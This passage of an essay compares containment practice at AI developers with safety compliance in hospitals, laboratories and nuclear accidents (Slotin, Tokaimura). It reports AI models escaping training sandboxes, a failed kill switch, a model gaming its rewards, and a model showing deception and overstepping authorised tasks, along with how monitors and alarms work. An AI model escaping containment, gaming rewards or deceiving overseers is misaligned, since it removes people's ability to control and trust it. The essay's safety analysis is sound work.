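Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. One set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is meant to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm, especially with chemical or biological weapons, and to protect its weights from theft. On 14 May 2025, eight days before ASL-3 first took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves the security standard had to stop.

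The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its change log, Anthropic described the amendment as a minor revision that excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". The policy counted employees as sophisticated if they had persistent access to systems that process model weights, so ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand theft by some of the people best placed to steal the weights.

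Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded certain groups from its scope on the ground that the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is a good reason to exclude a state that already has weapons experts, but a less convincing reason to exclude an engineer, who could sell the weights to people without such experts.

Critics said Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements. They doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had this kind of access. If they are right about the motive, the change resembles the way NASA moved its limit for turbine blades to where the cracks began.

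Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections before it had proof that they were needed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it started preparing them while its latest model did not require them. Its rules also apply the protections when it has not yet established that a model is safely below the threshold for needing them. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3.

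The excluded protection is one of the most troublesome for researchers. A company can often keep out outside thieves without affecting how staff work. Stopping theft by an employee who uses the weights every day means restricting that employee, for example by requiring a second person's approval or allowing access only through a controlled service. Anthropic may not have made the change for its researchers' convenience, but it did spare them some of these restrictions. Because the company made the change before the rule applied, nobody had to bypass the rule.

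An earlier revision had also moved the policy away from containment. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, the old policy had been about containment rather than just security, and the new one did not mention models copying themselves out. Anthropic may have covered these risks in other ways. But a company that focuses mainly on theft could easily give less attention to what its own models can reach during a test.

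### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

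Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, as a critic of the clause. A reasonable argument for OpenAI's position is that withholding a dangerous capability from customers may prevent little harm if it is already available elsewhere without safeguards. But a promise to remain more careful than a rival sets no minimum, because the rival can keep getting less careful. The argument also works badly for containment during development, because a rival's careless release doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to run an unreleased model in a weak sandbox.

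Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. In its original 2023 policy, it had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, developers whose models pass certain thresholds should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments, but Anthropic now promises only to "strive to advance" them.

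Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic still promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, and to publish details of capabilities and monitoring for models that could carry out serious sabotage.

gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes Anthropic's two main reasons for the split. The first was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." This resembles the race model, where a team that slows down alone mostly improves its rivals' chances. The second was that no company could keep some of the old commitments by itself. RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies.

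Critics, including gu-log, saw this as abandoning the policy's central pledge. Their case is strongest for measures that one company can manage. RAND's judgement is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't affect whether a company can check a sandbox for open connections. Companies also nearly always face competition, so a promise that lapses under competition may never bind them. On the other hand, a company with an impossible rule has to break it or reinterpret it, and staff who see that happen may take the other rules less seriously.

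Anthropic also said that the earlier versions of the policy had partly succeeded: they had given it an incentive to build stronger safeguards, ASL-3 had proved feasible, and other companies had adopted somewhat similar standards within months. All of this may be true, and it fits the pattern of the revisions, in which Anthropic kept the commitments it had found it could meet and loosened the ones that might have stopped it.

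### What the companies stopped

Even with the weaker promises, OpenAI accepted delays after the July 2026 incidents. It paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

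For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* observed that the pause was narrower than the word implies, and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. But OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no dollar figure.

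Part of the delay came from OpenAI's concern on 7 August that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, so the delay for customers probably lasted weeks.

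A second escape led to a longer stop. On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch then failed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for about a month, until 23 October according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), even though the access was limited and Reuters attributed it to a configuration error.

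Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had also dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. This is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready and no outside victim had forced it to act. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

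The table shows what had resumed by the latest available account.

| Work stopped | Length of pause | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research runs with code or internet-capable tools | Varied by workload | Some resumed; a significant number still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for deployment | Two weeks | Resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Presumably covered by the October restart |
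| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | About a month from late September | Resumed offline by 23 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | Successor released in November |
| Anthropic's outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Up to about a month | Resumed by 31 August under new rules |
| Anthropic's internal cybersecurity evaluations | Brief | Resumed by 31 August |
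| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most training resumed by 31 August; some environments still paused |

OpenAI changed its methods. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an "offline world" for its models and using its strongest models to attack the barriers. The attacking models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. By November, training environments had no internet connection, a monitor automatically stopped work if a model got online anyway, and OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

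Four years earlier, Jacob Hilton, who led OpenAI's WebGPT project, had argued that the burden such heavy restrictions placed on research was hard to justify. OpenAI changed its practice after its models escaped twice. Its new containment is also stricter than Babcock and his co-authors expected from companies in a race, though they did not consider what a race would look like after public break-ins.

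The overhead of monitoring is clearer. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company with a fixed supply of computers could therefore run about a sixth less of that work if it monitored everything. This is within the modest overhead that researchers close to human-level AI could be expected to accept, according to the 2017 containment guidelines. But before July, OpenAI had not used its monitors on the evaluations that caused the breach.

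### Costs that Anthropic accepted earlier

Some of Anthropic's delays came before anyone had discovered the break-ins. In February 2026 it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April and took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. If each engineer spent two months on this work, the total was 25 years of engineering time.

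These decisions are evidence against the view that companies act only after a public accident. They also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because better training environments make better models and stronger security protects weights that a competitor would like to have. Checking a contractor's sandbox has fewer commercial benefits, and Anthropic admits that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, in its security work.

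The same document gives a rare account of how staff treated warnings. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and each flag needed a person's judgement. This is close to what Babcock and his co-authors had predicted about tripwires, though the reviewers may have been overworked or mistaken rather than impatient. Anthropic does not say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed.

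OpenAI's new alarm procedure could run into the same difficulty. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the on-call team of 27 June, which advised against stopping a suspicious run, would have needed a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. But if the monitor often raises false alarms, staff will be under pressure to quickly judge each one a false positive and let the run continue as before.

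### Testimony from inside

Staff and former staff were less reassuring in autumn 2026. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed.

Robinson was in a good position to compare OpenAI's public reports with its internal practice. But "broken" could describe pressure on release dates, poor communication or open disregard for rules, and each would mean something different for containment. People who resign in protest are also likely to have a more negative view than colleagues who stay, though those who stay have reasons to be discreet, including keeping their jobs.

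Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

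Similar accounts from employees at two companies are stronger evidence than one resignation, but they are mostly evidence about the models, which can be hard to contain even if everyone follows the rules. The report doesn't establish that researchers bypassed any rules, and its unnamed employees may not be typical. It does make the consequences of a bypass look worse, and it weakens a common excuse for skipping containment, that staff don't believe their models are dangerous. Many of these employees evidently do believe it, and the companies are still running the models.

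Testimony from Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, is more directly about trading containment for convenience. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said a single such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. A frontier developer dismissed the concern and told him that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws by itself. The developer may not have gone on to do this, but the story suggests how readily someone short of test material can see live systems as a free source of it.

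Company leaders have concluded from the delays that AI developers should coordinate. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about a voluntary pause with rival companies. By December, OpenAI was describing its pauses as a competitive disadvantage and proposing that all developers prove their safeguards at agreed thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It did not specify the first threshold or how developers would pass it. Anthropic has also called for a coordinated system. Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, but the companies' own pauses show that they can take some precautions without them.

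Documents like these show what a company has promised and, if its account is accurate, which work it stopped. They are much weaker evidence of what an engineer does when a permitted package won't install. New rules sometimes provide indirect evidence. Anthropic is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, so employees must have been able to do that, but it's unclear how often they did. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This documentation could record who approved each exception, but it would miss cases where someone bypassed a rule without requesting an exception.

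Outside testers could check more of this, but Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". Some testers now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They spend that time testing it and have little opportunity to watch the people running it.

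## Surveys and observation of safety rules in laboratories and hospitals

Researchers have studied doctors, nurses and laboratory scientists much more closely than they have studied the staff of AI companies. Auditors have recorded who cleaned their hands on hospital wards, and researchers have surveyed thousands of scientists about whether they wear eye protection. Like many containment measures, these rules repeatedly take a little of a trained professional's time to prevent harm that is unlikely on any given day.

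### What scientists report about their laboratories

In 2012 a safety centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the publisher of *Nature* and a safety software company surveyed about 2,400 scientists, mostly in the United States and Britain. Of these, 86 per cent believed their laboratories were safe places to work, but just under half had suffered an injury, according to *Nature*'s report of January 2013 (reprinted in *Scientific American* as *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*).

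Those two figures conflict less than they seem to. The most common injuries were cuts and needle pricks, and a chemist with one cut finger in ten years may be right to call the laboratory safe. Other answers are harder to excuse. Thirty per cent had seen at least one injury that needed medical attention, and only 60 per cent had received training on the specific hazards they worked with. About two-thirds said that people worked alone in their laboratory at least several times a week, when nobody would be there to help after an accident. Working alone isn't always against the rules, so this doesn't count violations. Lab coats come closer to doing so, and 54 per cent admitted that they sometimes didn't wear one, according to Evans, in *Just how safe is working in a laboratory?*

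Scientists named "time and hassle" and apathy as the biggest barriers to better safety, but fewer than one in five said that safety rules had reduced their productivity. The rules may feel more burdensome than they are, which would be consistent with the compliance budget.

Senior scientists had a more positive view of safety than junior researchers. Ninety-four per cent of senior scientists thought appropriate safety measures were in place, compared with 69 per cent of juniors. Only 26 per cent of senior scientists said people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with about 40 per cent of juniors. Juniors spent longer at the bench, so they were probably better informed. If AI companies are similar, an executive's sincere account of how staff use a sandbox may be too favourable.

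The survey's respondents weren't a random sample. The organisers emailed people who had registered on *Nature*'s website, and research leaders who could pass the survey on. It had almost 100 questions, so the people who finished it may have cared more about safety than most, or had more complaints.

### Why universities do worse than companies

Schröder and colleagues analysed the American answers, which came from 991 researchers in academia, 133 in government and 120 in private industry. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) gives the share of each group who said they consistently wore protective equipment.

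| | Academic | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

Academic researchers were more than twice as likely as industrial ones to go without a lab coat or eye protection at least some of the time. They were also less likely to assess the risks before an experiment (18 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in industry), though even in industry fewer than half did so.

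Supervision probably explains part of the gap. A university laboratory usually has one head, the principal investigator, who chooses the experiments, wants the results and is also supposed to enforce the safety rules. UCLA's summary of the study, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), reports that 72 per cent of junior academics whose principal investigator did not actively support safety had seen or suffered three or more major injuries, compared with 36 per cent of those whose principal investigator actively checked on safety. Schröder cautioned that the link is not necessarily causal. For instance, a run of accidents could easily make people think badly of their supervisor. Both percentages also look oddly high, because only 30 per cent of the whole international sample had seen even one major injury. The difference between the two groups is therefore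 more informative than the percentages themselves.

Other explanations are plausible, but the surveys did not test them. *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* (Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues, 2022) mentions funding, labour relations and hiring. Hiring could matter through turnover, for example. Doctoral students who have learnt the equipment leave after a few years and beginners replace them, while a company can keep an experienced technician for decades.

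Companies and universities also differ in liability. Both can expect an investigation and a claim if they injure an employee, but Ménard and Trant point out that American workplace safety regulations don't apply to every university, or to everyone who works in a university laboratory.

Delays caused by safety rules hurt doctoral students more than industrial chemists. If a safety review holds up a chemist for a week, the company pays the chemist's salary as usual and absorbs the loss. A student held up for a week loses that time on their own thesis, and a faster group may publish first.

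The industrial figures may not be a better guide to frontier AI developers than the academic ones, even though these developers are companies. Like other companies, they have managers and security teams and can absorb a delay. But their researchers also compete to publish or release first, as academics do. And a chemical company pays for much of the harm when its own chemist gets burned, whereas an AI developer may pay for only a small part of the harm its model does elsewhere.

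Later surveys are smaller and no more reassuring. Ménard and Trant describe a pilot study of 56 people in Canadian university laboratories. In it, 88 per cent called safety a high priority in their laboratory, but only 40 per cent wore protective equipment whenever they worked, and 27 per cent never assessed risks beforehand. Ezenwa and colleagues sent a survey to about 150 heads of academic laboratories and received 31 replies. Roughly 90 per cent of those who replied had written procedures for hazardous work, but only about 70 per cent used a standard safety review for new or modified equipment. Careful people may be more likely to answer a safety survey, so the figures for the whole group could well be lower.

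*What Affects Researchers' Risk Perception in Academic Labs?* (Bechtold, 2018) reports a 2018 talk in which Schröder said that researchers wear coats and eye protection more when they think the risk is high, but wear gloves more regularly whatever they think of the risk, because gloves also keep bacteria and skin oils out of the experiment. Similarly, a sandbox that stops an agent from deleting the researcher's own files protects the researcher's work, while a rule against copying model weights does not.

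All of these figures are self-reported. Ménard and Trant argue that researchers who know they should wear protective equipment will tend to overstate how often they do. They also say that nobody had checked by watching them.

### Clean hands before and after the patient

Hospital staff carry infections between patients on their hands, so guidelines tell them to wash or use an alcohol rub before and after touching each patient. The rub takes seconds, but a nurse may need it dozens of times in a shift. *Compliance to Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Hospital Care* (Erasmus, 2012) includes a review that Erasmus and colleagues first published in 2010. It covers 96 studies from industrialised countries, and in most of them observers recorded how often staff cleaned their hands when the guidelines required it. The median compliance rate was 40 per cent.

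Individual results ranged from 4 to 100 per cent, and many of the studies were poor. Some did not specify which moments the observers had watched. The median is therefore a rough guide, but it is hard to conclude from the review that most staff followed the rule most of the time.

The median hand-cleaning rate was 32 per cent for doctors and 48 per cent for nurses. The difference by timing was larger, with staff cleaning their hands 21 per cent of the time before touching a patient and 47 per cent afterwards. The before and after medians were 13 and 43 per cent for doctors, and 46 and 53 per cent for nurses, though only 15 studies reported results by both profession and timing.

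Cleaning your hands before you touch a patient protects the patient, while cleaning them afterwards protects you and whoever you touch next. Staff have the same training and use the same hand rub in both cases, so the gap suggests that people take more trouble over a precaution when they benefit from it themselves. Other results in the review support this. All five studies that compared dirty tasks with clean ones found better compliance after the dirty ones. But of the ten studies that examined the patient's risk of infection, four found that staff complied more when the risk was higher, five found that they complied less, and one found no difference.

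Doctors who care about their patients may still fail to clean their hands. Dirty hands feel unpleasant immediately, but an infection appears days later and nobody can trace it to a particular handshake. Doctors who clean their hands on leaving one bed may also feel that their hands are still clean at the next. Some of the most vulnerable patients are in intensive care, where staff are very busy, and nine of 13 studies found lower compliance when the workload was higher.

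### What people do when nobody is watching

The 40 per cent figure is probably too high, because staff can usually see the observer. The tendency to behave differently under observation is called the Hawthorne effect, and several hospitals have measured it.

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and secret observation in a large Taiwanese hospital. The team used 38 open observers, mostly nurses, and 93 secret ones, mostly medical students on their rotations. The students memorised their observations as short codes and wrote them down later. The team compared 3,047 pairs of observations matched by type of staff, department, place and time of day. Hand hygiene compliance was 78 per cent with open observers and 55 per cent with secret ones.

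Two other hospitals used sensors to estimate what happened when no observer was there. The table puts the three results side by side.

| Hospital | With an open observer | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, whole hospital | 78% | 55% |
| São Paulo, intensive care | 65–71% | 40% |
| Germany, intensive care | 70% | About 53% (estimated) |

The São Paulo figures come from *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*. Its unobserved figure covers all 24 hours, so time of day may account for some of the difference.

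The German figures are from *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026). A trained student openly watched staff on ten mornings, while Wi-Fi-connected dispensers recorded every use. Staff used the dispensers 3.9 times per patient per hour with the student present, and 2.6 times at the same hours on other days. Rahe and colleagues treat this as a 24 per cent reduction and estimate true compliance at 53 per cent. But the fall from 3.9 to 2.6 is about 33 per cent, which would put true compliance nearer 47 per cent. The results also depended on who was observing, as a well-known hygiene specialist had regularly measured 80 to 85 per cent compliance in the same unit.

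Usage returned to its old level as soon as the student left. This suggests that the staff didn't need more training, since they knew what to do and did it while somebody watched. The dispensers also recorded usage all the time, and the hospital had already given staff feedback on how much antiseptic they used. Recording the behaviour of a whole room evidently had less effect than having a student there to watch.

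At another hospital, *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) tracked auditors' movements electronically. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour and dispensers out of sight 1.48 times an hour. In the few minutes before an auditor arrived, the rate was 1.50. But the auditors' presence made no significant difference inside patients' rooms.

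Estimates of how much observation distorts the figures vary widely. *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care* (Purssell, Drey and colleagues, 2020) found a range of 4 to 65 per cent, with a median of 36, in a small group of mostly weak studies. If the median of 40 per cent in Erasmus's review were inflated in the same proportion as the Taiwanese figure, the true median would be about 28 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the hospitals and methods were so different.

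Open observation can also give a false picture of who complies least. In Taiwan, open observers recorded 84 per cent compliance among nurses and 68 per cent among doctors, which fits the usual belief that doctors are worse. Secret observers recorded 54 per cent for nurses and 57 per cent for doctors. Between open and secret observation, compliance fell from 65 to 24 per cent in outpatient clinics, but only from 81 to 69 per cent in intensive care. An AI company that announced its audits in advance could be similarly wrong about which teams need attention.

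### Infections and escapes from biological laboratories

The available evidence on high-containment biology, where a lapse could start an epidemic, is mostly counts of accidents. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched journals, databases and news reports and found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 cases of a pathogen escaping containment.

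Most of the infections had little to do with high containment. Biologists sort pathogens into four risk groups, and 81 per cent of the infections involved group 2, which includes common *Salmonella*. One American outbreak among students and laboratory employees accounts for 109 cases. Only three infections involved group 4, the most dangerous. The escapes are more relevant, since 12 of the 16 involved group 3 pathogens, such as anthrax and the original SARS virus.

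Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69 per cent of the infections to procedural errors. Of the 16 escapes they list, they attribute ten to procedural errors and one to an engineering failure, and give no cause for the other five. "Procedural error" covers inadequate training, poor technique and choosing the wrong equipment as well as skipping a rule, so a technician who carefully followed a bad procedure could fall under it. Accident investigations are a better source on who made which decisions.

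The counts are a lower bound. No worldwide system requires laboratories to report infections, and the review could include only those made public in English, Chinese or German. It left out exposures that didn't make anyone ill. A laboratory worker who catches a disease already spreading in the surrounding city may never learn where they caught it. Of the 309 cases, 238 were in the United States, which probably reflects American reporting more than conditions in American laboratories. Nine online reports supplied more cases (166) than 85 journal articles did, so missing a few such reports could change the total a great deal.

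A newer review by some of the same researchers suggests that the first one missed many infections. In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as the first review. The three additional years can hardly explain the difference, although the two reviews may have used different criteria. Surveying laboratories directly also finds more infections. Blacksell and colleagues mention a 1951 American survey that contacted about 5,000 laboratories and identified 1,342 infections, though technicians then still sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth.

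Even a complete count of infections wouldn't give the rate at which technicians skip safety steps, because nobody knows how often they skipped one without getting infected. The public record of AI incidents has the same limitation.

### How far this carries over to AI

Laboratory scientists and nurses can hurt themselves by skipping a precaution. An AI researcher who opens a network connection is in no physical danger from it, and any harm will probably fall on strangers, as it did at Hugging Face. Containment is therefore more like cleaning your hands before you touch a patient, which is when hospital staff complied least. Many employees at frontier developers do fear their models, but they fear for the world in general, and the hospital studies give little reason to expect that danger to others will reliably make busy people more careful.

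The hazards in a laboratory also stay much the same. A strain of *Salmonella* is about as dangerous this year as last, so a suitable rule stays suitable, and a technician's ten years of experience with the strain are still useful. Schröder noted that people see less risk in hazards they are used to. This can be partly justified with a familiar bacterium, but much less so with a newly trained model. Bacteria also don't look for gaps in a procedure, whereas OpenAI's agents did.

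Regulators license and inspect much of the work with dangerous pathogens, while AI developers mostly write and check their own containment rules. External requirements seem to change behaviour. In the 2012 survey, almost two-thirds of British scientists used their organisation's approved risk assessment form, which the national safety regulator requires, compared with a quarter of Americans. But a completed form doesn't prove that anyone thought about the risk. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that strict regulation may help explain why they found so few infections with the most dangerous pathogens, but strict regulation also means that fewer people handle these pathogens.

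AI developers have one large advantage over hospitals, because a sandbox stays on until somebody turns it off, whereas nurses have to decide to clean their hands every time. The 40 per cent figure from hospital wards therefore shouldn't be applied to sandboxes or air gaps. Permission prompts are a closer match to hand-cleaning, because they also require a small effort dozens of times a day from someone who wants to get on with the job.

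## Accident investigations in nuclear and biological work

After a serious accident, investigators interview the people involved and read the procedures. They can often work out which required precaution was skipped, who decided to skip it, what they knew, who else knew, and how skipping it led to harm. Counts of infections and unwashed hands don't include these details.

Two of the three accidents below were criticality accidents, which are unintended nuclear chain reactions. They happen when enough uranium or plutonium comes together in a compact enough shape to sustain the reaction, and they expose anyone nearby to a burst of radiation. The third involved anthrax.

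### Louis Slotin's screwdriver

In 1946 Louis Slotin, a physicist at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, ran an experiment to measure how close a 6.2 kg plutonium core was to criticality. He lowered a beryllium dome over the core to reflect escaping neutrons back into it. The smaller the gap beneath the dome, the closer the core came to a chain reaction. Spacers could keep the gap from closing, but Slotin preferred to take them out, according to APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014), and he held the gap open with a screwdriver.

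People at Los Alamos knew this was dangerous. Nine months earlier, Harry Daghlian had dropped a neutron-reflecting brick on the same core and died 28 days later. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) recounts that Enrico Fermi, a leading physicist, warned Slotin he would be "dead within a year" if he continued. But Slotin had done the experiment many times without harm, according to The Atlantic's *The Atomic-Bomb Core That Escaped World War II* (2018).

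The best account of the accident is a report written a week later by Raemer Schreiber, a colleague who was in the room. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints it. On 21 May a physicist named Graves, who was going to do similar work while Slotin was away, asked for a demonstration. Slotin first said he didn't have the right materials, then remembered that there were cores in the room and offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if Slotin took two minutes but stay if he took half an hour. So a careful version might have taken about half an hour, and nobody was waiting for a result, since this was a demonstration.

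Two or three minutes after Slotin started, the screwdriver slipped and the dome closed. Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw the dome off almost at once, which stopped the reaction, but he had received about 2,100 rem, more than four times the dose that kills half of people without special treatment. He died nine days later. Seven other people received between 37 and 360 rem.

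Slotin may not have broken any rule. Schreiber wrote that the existing rules "were nominally complied with" and that Slotin had provided wedges to catch the dome, but they failed. The security guard, Patrick Cleary, remembered Slotin using the screwdriver to prise the domes apart and remove the spacers, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. If Cleary was right, the wedges may not have been in place. Malenfant found no evidence that the laboratory had adopted written procedures for these experiments, so using spacers may have been good practice rather than a requirement. After Daghlian's death, the laboratory had banned people from doing hazardous experiments alone. Slotin obeyed that rule, but having others present didn't protect him, and most of the people in the room had no part in the demonstration.

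None of them objected. Schreiber thought that everyone present who understood the work, himself included, was as responsible as Slotin. He doubted that new rules would prevent more accidents, and suggested moving people to another job as soon as they stopped being nervous. He also wanted each plan to be seen in advance by several people, any of whom could veto it.

Los Alamos suspended all assembly by hand until it had built a facility for doing such experiments by remote control. People still made mistakes and broke rules there. In April 1952 two people independently made the same error in a calculation, nobody drew the graph that the regulations required, and the staff assembled too much uranium. The uranium went critical, but nobody received any radiation because the staff were operating the equipment from a distance.

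### Seven batches at Tokaimura

In September 1999, three workers at JCO's uranium-processing plant in Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo, were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor. The uranium was 18.8 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, whereas JCO's usual product contained less than 5 per cent. For the more enriched uranium, JCO's licence set a limit of 2.4 kg and required workers to dissolve uranium powder in a special tank and pass the solution through a narrow column. A column of that shape lets so many neutrons escape that a chain reaction can't sustain itself.

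JCO had been departing from this procedure for years. Workers began dissolving some of the powder in steel buckets in 1993, according to Clefs CEA's *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), an analysis from France's atomic energy commission. The *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dates JCO's written change, made without the regulator's permission, to November 1996. A witness quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site* said buckets cut the work from three hours to 30 minutes. Another estimate puts the saving at about one hour.

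Managers approved the buckets, though accounts differ on which managers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of the Japanese findings (NRC 2000) says the manufacturing and quality divisions signed off without the safety division. Clefs CEA says JCO's safety group approved too. JCO's spokesmen told the media that the company hadn't shown the new procedure to Japan's regulator because it knew the regulator would reject it. The regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992.

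On 29 September the workers went beyond even the company's manual. The column had no stirrer, and its drain tap was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made it awkward to fill bottles. The workers therefore poured the solution from the buckets into a nearby tank that had a stirrer but was 45 cm wide and meant for a later step. Clefs CEA reports that their supervisor had first asked a production engineer about the change. The engineer saw no need to consult the safety managers, and the company's rules didn't require it. The NRC was not sure whether senior managers at the site knew about the change.

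The workers poured four batches into the tank on the first day without incident. At 10:35 the next morning, as they were pouring the seventh, the tank went critical. It held about 16 kg of uranium, nearly seven times the limit.

That figure suggests the workers' reasoning. The limit was 16 kg for the less enriched uranium they usually handled, and Clefs CEA concludes that they applied their experience with it to the new material. Nobody had posted the limits where they worked, and two of the three had never run this process before. They were standing next to the tank, so they would have had a strong reason to avoid a chain reaction if they had thought one possible. In the comparison described earlier, they probably estimated the risk as close to zero, and a larger penalty for breaking the rule would have done little to change their minds.

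The managers had less excuse. Foreign competition had cut JCO's profits, so the company had laid off about a third of its workforce in the previous year. It was also under pressure to deliver this order on time.

The chain reaction continued for about 20 hours. The two men who were pouring received 16–20 and 6–10 gray-equivalents, a unit that adjusts for the type of radiation. The higher dose was roughly comparable to Slotin's. They died 82 and 210 days after the accident. The supervisor, a few metres away, received 1–4.5 gray-equivalents and survived. The IAEA initially counted 69 people exposed. The NRC later cited an estimate of 436, including local residents, most of whom received low doses. The authorities evacuated 161 people and advised about 310,000 to stay indoors.

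The regulator revoked JCO's licence. In 2003 a court fined the company and gave suspended prison sentences to the former head of the plant and five other officials, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*.

JCO had used buckets for about six years without an accident, but each bucket held one batch of 2.4 kg. The workers were now combining seven batches in the tank, so the earlier record was no evidence that the tank was safe.

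### Anthrax leaves high containment

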